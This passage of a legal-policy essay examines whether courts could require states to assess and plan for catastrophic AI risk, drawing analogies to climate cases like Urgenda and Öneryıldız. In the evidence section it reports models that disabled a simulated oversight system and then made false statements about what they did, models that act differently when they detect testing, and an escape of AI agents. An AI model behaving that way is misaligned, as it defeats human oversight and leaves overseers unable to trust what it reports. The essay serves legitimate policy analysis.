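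This argument is quite similar to the German reasoning about future freedom. But the judges in 2021 could compare the emissions the law allowed with a rough estimate of the remaining carbon budget. Courts have no similar estimate of how many open-weight models can be released safely, since a hundred releases might do no harm or the next one might be too many. The argument could support controls on particular releases, but a court could not use it to decide how much parliament must do about AI in general.

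### The duty to protect life

Article 2(2) of the Basic Law suits the claim better, because it protects people's lives against any danger, including one that private companies create. But the pupil would face the same lenient review that defeated the climate complainants in 2021. The government could point to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A judge could hardly say that the state had taken no precautions, and would hesitate to call these completely inadequate.

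She could rely instead on the stricter standard from the collider decision. It requires the state to take suitable precautions if scientists discuss an intelligible path to catastrophe that experts cannot fully exclude. AI fits that description much better than black holes did. When a UN scientific panel published its first report on AI in July, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). However, the court set out the collider standard while refusing to hear a case, and it left the scientific assessment to ministers. It has never used the standard to find a breach.

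The pupil's best argument is therefore that ministers have made no assessment for the judges to defer to. In *Kalkar* the court said that every organ of the state must make every effort to recognise a possible danger in time. Judges can establish that ministers made no assessment without deciding what it would have found. The South Korean climate claimants won on the duty to protect because of a similar gap, in which the state had no targets for nineteen years. A claim about a complete gap seems to have a fair chance in Germany, but a claim that existing AI policy is too weak has very little chance.

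EU law would limit what even a successful claim could achieve. The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and Germany cannot freely add its own. Where EU law leaves member states no choice, the German court applies the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights instead of the Basic Law. The court could still require Germany to do what remains in its power, such as assessing the danger, preparing hospitals and power grids for an attack, and pressing for better EU rules.

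### Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention

If the pupil lived in Rotterdam, she could use the argument that won in *Urgenda*, probably through a foundation. She would have to show a "real and immediate risk" to life or welfare. It should be easier to show that the risk is immediate than it was for the climate, because the danger could arrive well within her lifetime. Showing that it is real would be harder, although the Dutch Supreme Court accepted that a sufficiently genuine possibility is enough.

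The European Court of Human Rights has long required states to regulate dangerous activities, whether public or private. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish dump in Istanbul, burying nearby homes and killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities in writing almost two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court found a breach of the right to life because officials had known of the danger and failed to do what was necessary.

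An AI claimant would look for a similar warning. At the launch of the panel's report, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). His statement helps a little, but it covers the whole field, whereas the Istanbul experts warned about one gas at one dump. A specific warning from a government's own AI testers would help far more.

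Dutch courts would be a better place for this claim than Strasbourg. The special rule that let the KlimaSeniorinnen association sue there was designed for climate change, and the court might not extend it to AI. Under the court's ordinary rule, people who fear a future breach must produce reasonable and convincing evidence that it is likely to affect them personally. In *Tauira v. France* (1995), inhabitants of French Polynesia complained about French nuclear tests in the Pacific. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened applications, rejected theirs because they had not met this standard. If they could not meet it, someone worried about a future AI system would struggle to do so too.

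### How the evidence compares

Climate claimants could rely on a nearly straight-line relation between emissions and warming, but no such relation exists for AI. Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, describe three conditions for a dangerous loss of control: AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, they would need a tendency to use it, and people would have to deploy them where they could do serious harm.

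Experts disagree about whether humans will lose control of AI. Some think even human extinction is plausible. Others expect AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems at the time could not yet cause a loss of control, but were improving in relevant ways.

That conclusion was published in February 2026 and used evidence from before December 2025, so it predates the escape of AI agents at OpenAI in July 2026 that the Californian complaint describes. The same month, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not.

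Laboratory results also need careful interpretation. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. This is good evidence that models can do such things, but weaker evidence about what they would do in ordinary use, because the instruction came close to asking for this behavior.

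A reassuring test result may also be unreliable, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. Climate scientists don't face this problem, because measuring the atmosphere doesn't change how it behaves.

Misuse is a good risk to start with, because a judge can understand it without a theory of machine behaviour. Pathogens are known to kill, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

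| | Climate change | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| How the harm arises | Warming rises roughly in line with total emissions | Through misuse, accidents or the behaviour of future systems, with no known formula |
| Expert opinion | Broad agreement on the cause, with a range for its effects | Agreement that AI is improving fast, disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is |
| Role of governments in the science | They approve the IPCC's summaries line by line | They nominate some experts, but do not approve the findings |
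| A figure for judges | Cuts of 25 to 40 per cent by 2020; carbon budgets | None |
| Harm so far | Measurable and growing | Cyberattacks and other incidents, but no catastrophe |

The biggest difference is that AI risk has no figure comparable to the range that governments had endorsed and the Dutch judges used. Bengio and colleagues say it is still hard to determine when a model is likely enough to undermine control that mandatory measures are justified. The members of the United Nations panel serve in a personal capacity, and their report does not represent the views of the UN or any government, so a state could accept all of it without committing to anything.

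Lawyers distinguish between preventing a known risk and taking precautions against an uncertain one. Climate cases are now mostly about prevention, while much of an AI case would be about precaution, where the law is less developed. Lalonde (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change*, criticises the International Court of Justice for leaving the precautionary principle too vague. Lalonde, a claimant in *La Rose*, also objects that courts tend to wait until at least part of the harm has happened. That delay is harmful in a climate case, but after a permanent loss of human control over AI, there might be no court left to hear the case, or none that could do anything about it.

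### Legal texts that could set a standard

Without a scientific threshold, judges would look for a legal one. The UN panel found dozens of instruments that try to build ethics and human rights into AI, but these instruments are fragmented, and people rarely measure whether they work. Two European texts matter most here.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test their models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them.

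The Act would help the pupil show that the danger is a proper subject for law and can be assessed. But its main duties fall on companies, it does not set an acceptable level of risk, and it does not apply to military or national security uses. It also gives ordinary people no right to make the Commission act against a developer.

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* imposes duties on states themselves, so it would be a more natural basis for a claim. States that join must take measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. But they have some choice about how to cover private companies, and they need not apply the treaty to national security.

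The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It had 21 signatories by mid-June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU ratified it in May, but that month's entry in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed no date for it to take effect for the EU. There is no sign that it has entered into force since.

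A treaty not yet in force can still count as "common ground", as the non-binding emissions range did in *Urgenda*. Risk assessment is the best candidate because both European texts treat it as a basic duty. Neither text requires a general halt to AI development, so that is a much weaker candidate.

### What a court could order

The climate judgment against Switzerland offers a model, since the Strasbourg judges required targets, evidence and updates without choosing the policy. For AI, a court could order the government to:

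- give the task of assessing catastrophic risk to a body that is independent of the developers
- publish the first assessment by a fixed date
- decide in advance which test results or incidents will trigger action, and what that action will be
- update the assessment and the plan after major incidents or advances, as well as at fixed intervals.

A judge could check all of this without understanding how a model works. There is also precedent for such a requirement. According to Bliss, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a 2022 American statute, already requires federal agencies to assess and mitigate existential risk. In 2025, twelve AI companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. A government could reasonably have its own plan for when those measures fail.

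The weakness is that a government could comply formally without changing its policies. Switzerland calculated a carbon budget from its own plans, and a ministry could likewise publish an assessment that finds existing policy just about sufficient. Judges could at least ask who wrote the assessment, what access its authors had to the AI models, and whether they answered the main warnings.

A shortage of experts would be a more practical obstacle. The UN panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A court may not impose an impossible burden, but it could require a government to hire specialists or share the work with other countries.

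A court could go further if it had evidence of a specific danger. For example, it might require rules on when operators may connect AI agents to the electricity grid and what those agents may do without human approval. Such rules would protect people in Germany wherever the developer was based. The court should leave the technical details to parliament or a regulator.

An order to halt AI development would be much harder to justify. It would restrict the rights of companies and researchers, so the state would need strong evidence that milder measures were not enough. A German order would also not reach most of the major developers.

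### National security and developers abroad

The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Companies in those two countries build almost all the leading general-purpose models. The pupil can sue Germany for failing to protect her from these models, but Germany can take only limited measures.

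Some smaller states have more influence over AI development than Germany. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could affect AI development worldwide through its export licences. A Dutch claimant could argue that using these licences to reduce AI risk is the country's share of the work. But it isn't obvious which exports would make the world safer, and judges are reluctant to take such decisions away from ministers.

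Governments increasingly treat the most capable AI models as a security matter. *AISN #77*, an AI safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners at the request of the US government, which wanted to assess the model's capabilities. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of concerns about their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A claimant could use these episodes to show that a state knows about the danger and can act quickly. The state would probably answer that the important evidence is secret.

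German judges give ministers wide discretion in this area. In July 2025 the Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by two Yemeni men whose relatives had died in an American drone strike. The men wanted Germany to do more to stop the United States from using Ramstein air base for such attacks. The court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad under narrow conditions, but found that those conditions were not met. German judges would similarly resist a claim that Germany must confront the United States over AI.

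In the United States, *DeShaney* would defeat most claims that the federal government must protect people from AI companies. Chinese courts cannot strike down national laws for breaching the constitution. Such claims are therefore weakest in the two countries with the most power over catastrophic AI risk. Another state could invoke the duty under customary international law to prevent harm to other countries, but neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

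### The speed of a lawsuit

The first and final judgments in *Urgenda* were 54 months apart. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend lasted for 54 months, the systems could complete tasks about 200 to 11,600 times longer. Nobody knows whether it will last, but even at the slower rate, the judges in the final appeal would be dealing with very different technology from the judges who first heard the case.

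Even specialists struggle to keep up with AI development. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to publish an early update because one report a year was no longer enough. If a court ruled on whether a particular safeguard was adequate, developers might stop using that safeguard before the appeal was heard.

A duty to keep assessing the risk would stay relevant longer than one tied to a particular AI model. Judges can also make an order effective during an appeal, as the Dutch courts did in *Urgenda* and, for the most part, in the Bonaire case. But if a government delays for two years, as many did on climate change, the damage could be far greater with AI.

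### How a court could entrench a mistake

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. A court order increases the risk of entrenching ineffective measures, because a constitutional ruling is much harder to correct than an ordinary regulation.

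Suppose a court had ruled in 2023 that the state must control every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and no others, which would have looked sensible at the time. Smaller models could since have become dangerous while officials kept watching the large ones, because developers have gained more and more from refining models after their initial training and from giving them more computing power when they answer questions. The EU's threshold has the same weakness, but the Commission can change it without asking a constitutional court.

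A mistaken order could also delay useful work. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, has helped researchers design drugs and develop vaccines. People who died sooner because a medicine was delayed would be as hard to identify as future generations, and they would not be in court either. Opponents of a data centre or chip factory might cite the risk of extinction when their real concern was noise or the view.

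These are good reasons for judges not to set technical limits or order a general halt, but they are much weaker reasons not to require the government to assess the risk and publish a plan. If later assessments show that the danger is small, the government can scale back its plan. The main drawback is that a court-approved process may lead people to trust a poor assessment, but that seems less risky than having no assessment at all.

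### A legal duty compared with a political promise

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, he promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill.

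Unlike a court, a prime minister can negotiate with the United States and China, and can change course within a week if the evidence changes. But Burnham's successor could drop the promised plan just as quickly, and nobody could sue to enforce it.

If the Leipzig pupil won under the right to life, a new German coalition could replace the plan, move the work to another ministry or conclude that the danger was smaller than its predecessor thought, but it would still have to assess the risk. Repealing the new law would recreate the gap that the court had found unconstitutional. The AI Act already limits German governments in a similar way, because the Bundestag cannot repeal an EU regulation. The EU's legislators can weaken the Act, though, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of its other rules.

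A political promise can also become evidence in a later case. The Dutch environment minister's 2009 letter helped Urgenda because it set out what the government thought necessary. Burnham's warning that AI may soon improve itself without human direction would make it harder for Britain to deny that it knew of the danger.

The Manchester Compact could matter even more if governments agreed on a specific measure, such as independent tests before the most capable models are released, and reaffirmed it over several years. The Dutch judges based their legal minimum on that kind of repeated endorsement. Courts would have far less to enforce if governments made only a general promise to keep humans in control.
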